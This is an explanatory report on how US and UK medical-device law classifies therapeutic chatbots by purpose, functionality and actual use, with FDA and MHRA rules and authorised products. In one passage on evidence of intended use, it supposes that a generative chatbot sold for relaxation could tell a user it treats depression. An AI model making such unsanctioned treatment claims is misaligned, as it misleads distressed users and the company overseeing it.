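# Regulating therapeutic chatbots by function while questions about their nature stay open

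## Therapeutic chatbots and what it means to regulate them by function

A therapeutic chatbot is software that converses with a person to relieve, treat or assess a mental health problem, however it is labelled. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, such software can count as a medical device, as pacemakers and thermometers do. Regulators decide whether a chatbot is a medical device, and how strictly to control it, by its purpose and what it does. They can do this without settling whether the software understands the user or whether anything like a relationship forms between them.

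Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. By that month the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its outside advisers.

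### Kinds of chatbot

The oldest kind of therapeutic chatbot works from a script. Some sixty years ago, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that picked a keyword out of the user's sentence and turned it into a prompt. If a user mentioned their mother, for example, ELIZA invited them to say more about her. The program did not understand what users wrote. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) recounts that users still found it comforting and empathetic, which surprised Weizenbaum.

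Woebot, an app that its maker closed in 2025, was a far more elaborate descendant. Woebot Health described it as a highly complex decision tree. Staff writers composed every line the program sent, clinicians reviewed the lines, and statistical classifiers helped interpret what the user typed. Scripting gave the company close control over what a distressed person might read, but it made the chats less lively. A Scientific American writer who tried Woebot and its competitor Wysa found them prescriptive and flat. Wysa also began with scripts but now combines them with generative AI, according to the survey *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026).

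Many of these products borrow from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured and usually short talking therapy based on the idea that thoughts, behaviour and mood affect one another. Patients learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to plan activities that may lift their mood, often through written exercises between sessions. These exercises break down into steps, which is presumably why a decision tree could deliver them.

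A generative chatbot composes its replies with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its maker can steer the replies but cannot read them all in advance. Therabot is the best-known example from a university. Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth has been developing it since 2019, using training conversations based on current practice in psychotherapy and CBT. The team has tested it in a randomised trial, and in July 2026 it was still in beta testing, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Ash is a commercial example, which Slingshot AI built on a foundation model (a large model that developers can build many products on) specialising in psychology. The company launched Ash in 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy" and called it a "consumer wellbeing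 app" in slides for the FDA's advisers.

Companion chatbots give people a friend, a partner or a character to talk to. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues, who ran the Therabot trial, wrote that such chatbots can be very engaging but that nobody trains or evaluates them to treat symptoms at a clinical level. Still, the line between companionship and therapy is blurry. Golden and Aboujaoude note that a character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" on Character.ai, a platform where people chat with invented characters, has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats.

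Companies sell general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for any task, and people also use them for emotional support. It is hard to tell how many people do so. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a survey in which 48.7% of 499 American adults with self-identified mental health conditions had used such tools for help, but the respondents came from a non-random online sample, so the figure is weak evidence about the population at large. OpenAI, which does not offer ChatGPT as a treatment for anything, estimates that about 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or some 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

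### Device law in outline

Device law places most duties on the manufacturer, the company that puts the product on the market under its own name. The regulators are the FDA in the United States, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the United Kingdom, and national authorities in the European Union. In Europe and the UK, outside assessment bodies that the authorities appoint do much of the reviewing.

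The first step is to decide whether the product is a medical device, which is called qualification. The statutory definitions depend on the product's intended purpose. US law covers articles that their makers intend for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, and the British and European definitions are similar. A program can meet such a definition without controlling any hardware, and regulators then call it software as a medical device.

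A product that does not qualify as a medical device is not subject to the rest of the system's rules. This is normally the case for wellness products, which companies offer for general wellbeing and not for a disease or condition. The FDA says that most mental health apps on the market are offered as consumer wellness apps, without its review or authorisation. Qualification is therefore the decision with the largest consequences for a company choosing what to write on its website.

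A product that qualifies as a medical device is then assigned a risk class, which determines how much scrutiny it gets before sale. American law has three classes. Devices in the lowest class generally need no premarket review, while makers of high-risk devices must show safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product. Under the British rules, which the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* explains for this field, manufacturers certify Class I devices themselves and register them with the agency. An outside body must approve devices in Class IIa and above.

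After a product goes on sale, manufacturers in the United States must report certain harmful events and product faults to the FDA, and patients and clinicians may report them voluntarily. This reporting matters more for a generative chatbot than for a thermometer because the chatbot's underlying model may change and its range of possible replies has no fixed limit. A trial before launch samples only a small part of what the chatbot will eventually write.

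### Three meanings of "function"

In practice, "function" covers three different things when regulators classify chatbots by it, and a chatbot can look like a medical device under one but not another.

*Intended purpose*, or "intended use" in US law, is the use that the manufacturer means the product to have. The manufacturer's own statement doesn't settle the matter, since regulators also infer the purpose from labels, instructions and advertising. Under the American rule, they can also consider the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Wysa's *Instructions for Use* (2025) carefully describe the app as offering wellbeing support through evidence-based techniques for managing mood, and state that it "does not constitute medical prevention or treatment for any specific condition(s)". The exercises draw on CBT, among other approaches, and users find them under topics such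 as low mood, worry and sleep. According to the document's change record, the company revised the text in November 2025, partly to emphasise emotional wellbeing. A company can change its product's stated purpose in this way without changing the software, though a regulator may look beyond the wording.

*Functionality* is what the software does with its inputs to produce its outputs. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports a trial of Woebot that randomly assigned 160 people to one of two versions of the same guided self-help programme, which used CBT for mood and anxiety. In one version the replies followed rules, and the other added generative elements. The two versions had the same purpose and differed only in functionality.

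*Actual use* is what people do with the product, whether or not the manufacturer intended it. For example, OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some people use it as a therapist.

The regimes weigh these three differently. In the United States, whether a product qualifies as a medical device depends mostly on its purpose. Functionality serves as evidence of that purpose, and the FDA also looks at it when considering whether a malfunction could endanger a patient. The MHRA tests medical purpose and functionality separately, and a product must pass both tests to count as software as a medical device. European guidance likewise excludes software that only stores, transmits or looks up data.

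The role of actual use is the least settled. The MHRA tells manufacturers to check their stated purpose by "monitoring how a product is actually being used", so use can count against the label. Under the American rule, however, a firm with an authorised device does not take on a new intended use merely because it knows that healthcare providers are using the device for something else. Much of the dispute about therapeutic chatbots is over which of the three should prevail when they differ, as when a depressed person works through CBT exercises in an app whose label mentions only wellbeing.

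### The questions about nature

None of these tests depends on a view about what a chatbot fundamentally is. At least four such questions stay open.

The FDA gave its advisers a hypothetical device to discuss, a prescription chatbot for major depressive disorder. The description credits the underlying model with "contextual understanding" and adds that its outputs "mimic a conversation with a human therapist". A philosopher might object that these phrases conflict, since the first implies that the chatbot understands the user and the second implies that it only imitates someone who does. The advisers did not have to decide whether it understands, because they were asked about benefits, risks, trial design and labelling.

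A therapeutic chatbot can be seen as a tool, like an elaborate workbook that patients use on themselves, or as an agent that carries out the treatment itself. The MHRA lists both "AI therapist" and "digital CBT" among its examples of tasks that probably fall under treatment or alleviation, without distinguishing between them. The FDA does consider whether a clinician supervises the device or it runs on its own, but that distinction concerns who would notice a mistake and does not settle whether the chatbot is an agent.

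Psychotherapists use the term "therapeutic alliance" for, roughly, the bond between patient and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks, and they measure it by questionnaire. Golden and Aboujaoude report that users of the chatbot Therabot rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human providers. These scores are evidence of how the users felt, but a patient questionnaire cannot establish whether anyone, or anything, shared the bond with them.

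Regulators address whether a chatbot appears to have experiences and leave open whether it does. Woebot Health observed that large language models create a strong impression of knowing things or of having "some kind of sentience" when it argued against using them in mental healthcare at that stage. In 2024, the FDA's advisers warned that human-like output may give users an impression of human intelligence, and that users may then rely on the device too much. Whether or not the impression is true, this is a risk that manufacturers can test for and design against.

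Leaving a question open means writing a rule that officials can apply without answering the question, even if they consider it meaningful and important. This practice is much older than AI. The MHRA's examples include two statements of purpose for a product for poor sleep. In the first, the product supports the treatment of poor sleep only for wellbeing and only where the problem is below the level of a diagnosable condition. It has no medical purpose, provided that nothing else about the product suggests otherwise. The second statement extends the same support to poor sleep at clinical levels, for instance as part of insomnia disorder, which gives the product a medical purpose. Scientists still disagree about what sleep is ultimately for, but the MHRA can classify the product without settling that question because no theory of sleep would change whether the product has a medical purpose.

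If a therapeutic chatbot counts as a medical device, its manufacturer still has to show that it is safe and that it works, however the rules are drafted. The regulator sets aside only the question of the chatbot's nature, as long as evidence about its effects can be gathered without answering it.

### One chatbot under three labels

A made-up product helps to keep the legal tests apart. Suppose that a company builds a generative chatbot which leads its users through CBT exercises. It asks what happened during the day, helps the user to write down a troubling thought and the evidence for and against it, and suggests a small activity for tomorrow. The company can sell it under any of three labels:

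- Label A: "helps you unwind"
- Label B: "for low mood"
- Label C: "treats major depressive disorder"

All three cases have the same model, exercises and screens. Their actual use may well overlap too, because a person with undiagnosed depression could choose any of them. Only the claim differs, whereas in the Woebot trial the purpose stayed the same and the software varied.

Label C names a diagnosis and closely resembles the FDA's hypothetical device. Label A names no health problem. Label B is harder to classify because "low mood" can describe a bad week or a symptom of depression, and the company may be content to let the buyer decide which. American, British and European regulators each have to classify all three. The chatbot understands and experiences the same things, if anything, under every label, so if the law treats A differently from C, the chatbot's nature cannot be the reason.

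## How United States law decides whether a chatbot is a medical device

In August 2026, the FDA wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that works for device makers, quotes the line from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments and changes no policy. The line describes existing law. Whether a product is a device depends on what the company intends it to do for its users, not on whether it contains a language model. American law determines device status through a definition, an exclusion and a rule about evidence.

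### The definition and the exclusion

The definition of a device is in section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It opens with a list of things such as instruments, machines, implants and contrivances, and extends to any "similar or related article". The FDA's 2025 briefing paper for its advisers reproduces the conditions that turn such an article into a device. One is a listing in an official pharmacopoeia, which has no bearing on chatbots. Otherwise the manufacturer must intend the article for one of these purposes:

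- to diagnose disease or other conditions, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease
- to affect the structure or any function of the body, without relying mainly on chemical action or on being metabolised

The condition about chemistry separates devices from drugs, so a tablet sold for depression is a drug and a chatbot sold for depression is a device.

Software is not in the list, but the definition ends by excluding certain "software functions", which implies that others can be devices. Because the exclusion applies to functions rather than whole apps, the FDA can regulate an insomnia treatment without regulating a general sleep diary in the same app.

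Taken alone, the wording about bodily functions would cover a very wide range of products. A meditation app that calms its users may slow their breathing and pulse, and a strict reader could call that an intended effect on a function of the body. Congress dealt with such products in 2016 by adding section 520(o) to the Act. Among other things, this section excludes from the definition of a device any software function that a company intends for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided that it is unrelated to diseases or conditions. Software that encourages regular bedtimes for general health fits the exclusion, but not if the company offers it to relieve insomnia.

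### What counts as evidence of intent

The definition and the exclusion both depend on what a company intends, so the FDA needs a way to establish that intent. An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. "Objective" means that outsiders infer the intent from evidence, whatever the company privately had in mind. Besides the labels, advertising, design and distribution already mentioned, the evidence can include what sales staff tell customers.

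The FDA amended this rule in 2021 to settle what happens when a company merely knows that people use its product for another purpose. The older text required the company to supply labelling for that other use, and companies feared that learning of an unapproved use could turn it into an intended one. The FDA deleted that requirement. A company's knowledge can still count as evidence of intended use, for instance when it knows that people use its product for a purpose that its labels and advertisements never mention. But knowing that healthcare providers use a device for other purposes is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use.

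This protection applies only to devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only to their use by healthcare providers. A company that sells an unreviewed wellbeing chatbot directly to consumers meets neither condition. If the company learns that thousands of customers are treating their own depression with the chatbot, the FDA can consider that knowledge together with the other evidence. It is uncertain how much weight that knowledge would carry without any supporting claim from the company.

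Evidence of intended use is harder to interpret for generative chatbots. In slides for a 2024 meeting on generative AI, the FDA listed defining the intended use of a product with open-ended inputs and outputs as one of the scientific challenges. A reviewer can read every line of a scripted chatbot and see whether any of them offers treatment. But a generative chatbot sold for relaxation might tell a user that it can treat their depression, even though nobody at the company wrote or wanted that sentence. Under the rule, statements by the firm and its representatives count as evidence of intended use, but it is unclear whether a generated reply is such a statement.

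Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises device companies to consider a tool's realistic outputs and interactions as well as their own claims about it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) goes further and predicts that the FDA will characterise a device by substance and context, whatever its label says. But both law firms are interpreting a discussion paper, and the FDA has not turned either reading into a rule.

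### Three levels of oversight

According to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the FDA distinguishes between software that is not a device, low-risk functions under "enforcement discretion", and devices that require review before sale. A product under enforcement discretion is legally a device, but the FDA does not currently intend to enforce the requirements that may apply to it.

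One of the FDA's examples is software that helps patients with a psychiatric diagnosis keep up their coping skills by offering a "skill of the day" they can open when their anxiety rises. Another provides education, reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction.

The coping-skills app is for people with a diagnosis, so it does not count as a lifestyle product, but the FDA does not actively oversee it because the risk is low. Functionality matters in the American test because it affects risk. An app that displays one coping technique can do only limited harm when it goes wrong, whereas a chatbot that composes its own answers to a suicidal patient can do a great deal. Both products meet the definition of a medical device because they have a medical purpose, but only the chatbot is likely to face active oversight.

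Enforcement discretion also gives a company less security than being outside the device definition. The FDA describes it as its intention "at this time" and can revise the policy, whereas the exclusions in section 520(o) are set by statute.

### Classes and routes to market

The FDA assigns each device to Class I, II or III, with more regulatory control at each step and Class III for the highest risks. "General controls" apply to all classes unless a regulation grants an exemption. These require companies to register their establishments, list their devices, maintain a quality system and report certain problems to the agency. The FDA may add "special controls", which can include clinical data, software testing or specific warnings. So far it has written these for particular types of device.

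There are three main routes through premarket review:

- *Premarket notification*, or 510(k), is for low- to moderate-risk devices that resemble an existing one. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, which is called the predicate. The FDA compares the two products' intended use and technology, and their performance in tests where needed.
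- *De Novo classification* is for novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. A successful request creates a new type of device with its own regulation, and later products can use the first one as their predicate.
- *Premarket approval* is for high-risk devices, whose makers cannot rely on a predicate.

The FDA clears a 510(k), grants a De Novo request and approves only devices that go through premarket approval, although people often call all three "FDA approval".

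The choice of route matters a great deal to a small software company because a De Novo applicant has to work out with the FDA what evidence is needed for a new kind of product, and its competitors then benefit from the answer. This has already happened once with software for behavioural therapy.

### The class for computerised behavioural therapy

In 2017, the FDA granted a De Novo request for reSET, a program for people with substance use disorders. The resulting regulation, 21 CFR 882.5801, covers any "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders". It was still in force in July 2026, when eCFR's *Title 21* (2026) listed it among the neurological therapeutic devices, between a cranial electrotherapy stimulator and a transcranial magnetic stimulation system. These products have little in common physically, but the regulations group them together because companies offer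 them all for treating the brain or mind.

FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* (2025) reproduces the regulation. It covers prescription devices that give patients a computerised version of behavioural therapy for a specific condition, alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. These devices are in Class II, with special controls that cover clinical data, software and labelling.

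The company must provide clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder and validate the model as the device implements it. If the software delivers CBT for depression, for example, the company needs evidence that CBT works in that form, because the many trials in which human therapists delivered it are not enough.

The software controls require detailed specifications, verification, validation and a hazard analysis. The documentation must demonstrate that the device effectively implements the therapy model. A company with a scripted program can do this by showing which screen follows which answer. Doing so would be much harder with a generative chatbot, because its replies vary even when users write the same thing.

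The labelling must include instructions with images, a list of compatible devices, and a warning that the product is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication. Physicians also receive a summary of the clinical testing.

These controls reflect the kind of software the FDA had in mind. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a set of slides for the agency's advisers, matches the controls to three risks: ineffective treatment that lets the condition worsen, software failure that delays access, and mistakes in using the device. The list does not include harmful replies generated by the software, presumably because the existing products could not produce them.

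Scott listed six products in this class as of November 2025:

| Product | Condition and main limits |
|---|---|
| reSET | Substance use disorders, except in patients on opioid replacement therapy, those who misuse only alcohol and those whose primary drug is an opioid |
| reSET-O | Opioid use disorder, to keep patients in outpatient treatment that includes buprenorphine and rewards for progress |
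| Somryst | Chronic insomnia |
| MamaLift Plus | Mild to moderate postpartum depression |
| Rejoyn | Symptoms of major depressive disorder in patients taking antidepressants |
| Daylight | Generalised anxiety disorder |

Two of the six are for depressive disorders. Innolitics' database page *Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device For Depressive Disorders* dates the clearance of Rejoyn to 30 March 2024 and that of MamaLift Plus to 22 April 2024. Both went through the 510(k) route. The limits in the table show that the claims are narrow. Rejoyn, for example, is only for symptoms of one depressive disorder in people who already take medication for it.

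The FDA has created separate classes for some related uses, including digital therapy for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Devices under 882.5801 require a prescription, but adults can get one of the ADHD products, EndeavorOTC, over the counter.

### What the FDA has authorised

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices. They covered conditions such as insomnia, depression, anxiety, ADHD, autism, eating disorders and substance use disorders, and most needed a prescription. According to the FDA's briefing paper, none used AI.

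That last statement is probably too broad. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, points out that the FDA's own list of AI-enabled devices includes six aids for diagnosing autism. The briefing paper counts autism among mental illnesses and autism diagnosis aids among digital mental health devices, so the FDA's figures are hard to reconcile with its definitions. At the same meeting, the head of the agency's device centre made a narrower statement that avoids the problem. According to the FDA's summary, she said that none of the authorised AI devices involved *generative* AI for mental health conditions.

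The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 authorisations by 4 September 2026. It still included no generative AI product for a mental health condition when Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked it on 29 September for the app maker veisund. The GAO reached the same conclusion in its November report. The FDA had continued to clear other kinds of software for psychiatric patients. According to Moen, it cleared Motivista, a prescription program for certain symptoms of schizophrenia that does not use conversational AI, on 30 July 2026.

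It is less clear whether the FDA has authorised a generative device for any illness. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not. But McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company UpDoc had announced clearance in June of what it described as the first software as a medical device with patient-facing large language models.

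The FDA's records partly explain the conflict. The agency cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as a "Calculator, Drug Dose", according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) database entry, number K253281. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a prescription product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting doses and the target blood glucose. Patients then report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software computes the next instruction from the clinician's settings.

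The summary refers to a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model. It states that future changes under the company's agreed plan must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the same inputs always lead to the same dose. Innolitics describes the product as a deterministic protocol with a conversational interface.

Both announcements can therefore be accurate if a "generative AI-enabled device" means one whose medical function is generative. If the term covers any device that includes generative AI, the spokesperson was wrong, assuming UpDoc describes its product correctly. In a 2024 paper, the FDA defined generative AI as models that imitate the characteristics of their input data to generate synthetic content, including text, and a language model that converses with patients fits that definition. It is unclear from the public documents which meaning the spokesperson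 intended. Either way, UpDoc's product is for diabetes, and the FDA has not authorised a generative chatbot for mental health.

UpDoc also illustrates regulation by function. The FDA found that UpDoc, an agent that talks to patients, had the same intended use as an earlier insulin-dosing system called d-Nav, and cleared it as equivalent without a clinical study. The conversation did not put the product in a different class. The maker of a therapeutic chatbot could not easily copy this approach. UpDoc uses fixed rules to determine the dose, and conversation to collect data and pass on instructions. In talking therapy, the conversation is most of the treatment, so a company could hand over much less to fixed rules.

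Limbic's generative AI voice agent, which provides CBT through phone calls, is operating under FDA supervision without having been through premarket review. Limbic is taking part in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which, according to MedTech Dive, exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. Participation is not an authorisation and does not create a predicate for other companies.

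### The three labels under American law

Under Label A ("helps you unwind"), the example chatbot is probably not a device. The label mentions no disease. Relaxation might count as an effect on a function of the body, but the healthy-lifestyle exclusion would then apply. The company could start selling the chatbot without asking the FDA.

The software's design is the weakest part of the company's position, because design can be evidence of intended use, and writing down a troubling thought and the evidence against it is a standard exercise in treating depression. But the same exercise appears in self-help books and workplace stress courses, so it doesn't prove much by itself. The case against the company would be stronger if the company advertised to people searching for depression treatment or added a questionnaire that scores the severity of depression. Selling the same software elsewhere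 under Label C would be riskier still, because the company would have said itself that the software treats a disease.

Label B, "for low mood", is ambiguous enough that it could lead to any of the three levels of oversight. For its advisers' meeting, the FDA used the standard psychiatric definition, under which a disorder involves a clinically significant disturbance associated with significant distress or disability, so a bad week would not qualify. But the exclusion covers only software that is unrelated to a disease or condition, so it would not cover a product for low mood as a symptom of depression.

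Whether the chatbot is a device would then depend on the rest of the evidence. If the company's website promotes the chatbot for shaking off a bad day, it probably stays outside the definition, and the FDA's guidance on general wellness products may give the company more leeway. If the website features people living with depression, the chatbot looks like a device. The company could then argue for enforcement discretion by comparing its product with the coping-skills app, but holding open-ended conversations with depressed people is much riskier than giving a daily tip.

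The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper leaves open which generative functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the paper drew hundreds of comments. For now, a company with Label B has to decide for itself whether its product is a device, or ask the agency.

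Label C, "treats major depressive disorder", makes the chatbot a device. The company claims to treat a disease, so the exclusion does not apply, and a generative chatbot for patients with major depression is too risky for the company to expect enforcement discretion. The device's class and regulatory route remain open.

The easiest route would be a 510(k) with Rejoyn as the predicate. To fit 882.5801, the company would have to sell the chatbot on prescription, for use alongside a clinician's treatment, with a warning that it is not a standalone therapy. The claim on Label C contains none of these limits, so the company would need to narrow it. The technology would still be an obstacle, because the FDA compares technology as well as purpose in a 510(k). The FDA's summary of the November 2025 meeting describes the existing regulations as covering non-AI therapeutics that accompany usual care,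 and the agency could decide that a chatbot that composes its replies raises questions that did not arise with Rejoyn.

The company should therefore expect to make a De Novo request, with a clinical trial and special controls written for generative replies. The same would apply if it wanted to sell the chatbot over the counter as a complete treatment, since 882.5801 allows neither over-the-counter sale nor use as a complete treatment. If the FDA concluded that no special controls could contain the risk, the chatbot would fall into Class III and need premarket approval.

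## How the United Kingdom tests purpose and functionality

British officials test a program's functionality separately from its purpose, whereas in American law functionality matters mainly as evidence of purpose and risk. The MHRA explains how to apply both tests in its guidance on digital mental health technology, which reached version 1.3 in July 2026.

The MHRA wrote the guidance with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS). The guidance explains how the agency reads the law but is not law. In Great Britain, the law is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whose definition of a device resembles the American one but also mentions monitoring disease. Northern Ireland follows the European Union's newer regulation.

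### A clinical task and a clinical target

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task directed at a clinical condition or symptom. The task is usually easy to identify because the MHRA gives everyday examples for each verb in the legal definition. Treatment includes AI therapists, digital CBT, and teaching that builds knowledge and skills. Diagnosis includes symptom checkers and triage, and monitoring includes tracking a score or graphing someone's progress. These examples cover nearly everything a therapeutic chatbot does, so borderline cases mostly depend on whether the task is directed at a clinical condition or symptom.

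Software that tracks anxiety levels, for example, monitors a clinical target, while software that tracks an athlete's mental performance monitors something that isn't clinical. The target can be any condition or symptom in a standard catalogue such as the World Health Organization's ICD-11, at a level that a clinician could diagnose or would consider relevant. A product that helps with worrying has a clinical target if its users could include people with an anxiety disorder, even if the manufacturer doesn't name an illness.

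Two kinds of claim give a product a medical purpose even when its users' symptoms are mild. The company may claim that the product prevents illness, such as a sleep app that can prevent depression, or that it helps people already diagnosed with another condition. The MHRA's examples of the second kind are a product that reduces stress for people with epilepsy and one that targets mild low mood in people with cancer. If the company offered the same stress product to everyone for mild stress, it would be a wellness product.

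### Evidence from actual use

A wellbeing label does not protect a company if other facts suggest that the product is for people with clinical symptoms. The MHRA lists three such facts:

- The labelling, instructions or promotional material point towards clinical use.
- The product includes a standard questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9 for depression, and people can go on using the product whatever they score.
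- An NHS service uses or recommends the product.

A company controls its advertisements and questionnaires but not what NHS staff recommend, and those recommendations can turn a wellness product into a medical device. In the MHRA's sixth worked example, a manufacturer's website describes a product as a way to improve wellbeing. However, the company suggests on social media that the product reduces the risk of depression, or primary care staff regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression, or both. Either fact is enough for the MHRA to infer a medical purpose.

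The company can then treat the product as a device and make its publicity and evidence consistent with that. Its only other option is to remove every hint of mental illness from its publicity and ensure that clinicians do not recommend the product and that nobody uses it for a medical purpose. The company can easily remove a social media post, but it cannot stop a doctor from mentioning the app to a patient. It would also struggle to find out whether its users are depressed without asking them. If it asks with the PHQ-9, it has to turn away people with high scores, or the questionnaire becomes evidence of a medical purpose.

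This goes further than the American rule, which protects some companies that merely know how clinicians use their products. But use is only evidence of what the manufacturer intends, and the MHRA does not say how often clinicians must recommend a product before the recommendations count as regular, or what share of users may have a diagnosis. A company whose wellbeing chatbot has become popular with depressed people can learn from the guidance that this may indicate a medical purpose, but not how much such use is enough.

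### Low and high functionality

The MHRA has developed the European exclusion for simple data handling into a detailed scheme for mental health products. Manufacturers divide a product into functions, such as signing in or drawing a graph, and list the computational tasks within each function. Four kinds of task count as low functionality:

- A: storing information unchanged
- B: passing information on without changing or prioritising it
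- C: showing fixed content that the user selects, like a chapter of a digital book
- D: performing a calculation that the user can easily verify

Three kinds count as high functionality:

- E: responding to the user with interactive or personalised output
- F: performing a calculation that the user cannot easily verify
- G: processing information with AI

A function has low functionality only if all its tasks fall under A to D. A function with a medical purpose and high functionality is likely to be a medical device. The manufacturer can then have that function regulated separately or together with the rest of the product.

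Category D requires the company to tell users what the tool is for, how it works, what its limits are, how the company developed and validated it, and where to get more information. The company must also run studies showing that typical users can reliably spot a wrong score without a calculator. The PHQ-9 can qualify because it only adds up nine answers, each worth 0 to 3. In the MHRA's example, a user who scores 12 can see each answer, the sum and the band for moderate depression. The category exists only in British guidance, so a company seeking European certification cannot rely on it.

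The MHRA gives 29 examples of functions, several of them in pairs that do much the same job in different ways:

| Low functionality | High functionality |
|---|---|
| Signing in through a fixed form | Signing in by chatting with a generative chatbot |
| Writing down thoughts in a digital worksheet | Writing a distressing thought on a leaf and watching it float down a river |
| Texting a human coach, who replies within 24 hours | Texting an AI coach, companion or therapist |
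| Seeing PHQ-9 scores on a graph | Seeing the same graph with red flags for scores far above the average |

Human and AI coaching may look alike on the user's screen, but with a human coach the software only stores and delivers messages that a person writes. With an AI coach, which the MHRA calls Function 24, the software composes the replies. The MHRA's entry treats compassion only as a feature of these replies, which are given "in a compassionate manner" and may include personal advice and suggested exercises. The same entry covers AI coaches, companions and therapists. All of them process what the user writes and compose a reply, so their functionality does not depend on whether a companion and a therapist have quite different relationships to a person, as a philosopher or a user might think.

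The floating leaf example shows that software can have high functionality without any AI. The MHRA also gives the example of a game in which a wise owl helps players learn CBT skills, which counts as high functionality because it responds to what the player does. A scripted chatbot such as Woebot would presumably count as high for the same reason. The functionality test mainly excludes digital workbooks, video courses and message services. It rarely changes the result for therapeutic chatbots, so whether they qualify as medical devices depends mostly on the purpose test.

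### AI counts by itself

The two sign-in functions are the clearest sign that the British test is not neutral about technology. Both store a few personal details. The MHRA rates the fixed form as low and the chatbot as high, because the chatbot also processes information with AI, which falls under category G. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the form asks for an email address and the chatbot asks about symptoms instead. But AI processing is the only task the MHRA lists for the chatbot and not for the form.

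The sign-in chatbot has high functionality, but it is a medical device only if it also has a medical purpose. The MHRA says that purely administrative support, such as booking an appointment, has no medical purpose, so a chatbot that only took names and dates of birth would probably fall outside the rules. One that asks about symptoms is closer to being a medical device, particularly if the answers affect the treatment that follows.

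The result is similar for software used by clinicians. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA does not regulate some AI tools that listen to consultations as medical devices, provided they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Performing a clinical task brings such a tool closer to device status, as in the MHRA's example of one that suggests diagnoses without letting the clinician review its reasoning.

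Low functionality covers work that a user could do on paper or check at a glance, so someone is likely to notice an error. Users cannot check a language model's reply this way, and a depressed person may struggle to judge whether the advice is sound. This may be why the scheme includes category G, which means officials don't have to decide how easily users can check each use of AI. But the category also covers trivial uses, such as a model that only puts a list of relaxation recordings in order.

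The FDA's statement that it does not regulate generative AI "as such" fits the British test less well, because the technology can determine the result of half of the MHRA's test. Officials still need to know only how the software works, which they can learn from its technical documentation, and not whether a language model understands anyone. The MHRA's guidance does not define AI, but this matters little for chatbots, because a program too simple to count as AI would usually fall under category E or F anyway.

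### Risk classes

Software that qualifies as a medical device still needs a risk class. The 2002 regulations implement three older European directives, and their classification rules cover everything from X-ray machines to apps. Software falls under the rules for "active" devices, which are roughly those that need a power source. The MHRA identifies these as the most relevant to mental health software:

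- *Rule 9* puts therapeutic devices that deliver energy to the body, or exchange energy with it, in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if they could do so in a hazardous way.
- *Rule 10* puts several kinds of diagnostic device in Class IIa, including those that allow "direct diagnosis" or monitor vital physiological processes. Monitoring goes up to Class IIb where a change, for instance in breathing, could put the patient in immediate danger.
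- *Rule 12* puts all other active devices in Class I.

Software that controls another device takes that device's class. An app that sets the current in a brain stimulation headset is therefore in the same class as the headset.

Rule 9 does not apply to a chatbot that only provides treatment, because it delivers no energy. Rule 10 does not apply either, because the chatbot makes no diagnosis and does not monitor breathing or heartbeat. It therefore falls under Rule 12, which places it in Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. This is an inference, since the MHRA never classifies a treatment chatbot by name, but the rules as written are hard to interpret differently.

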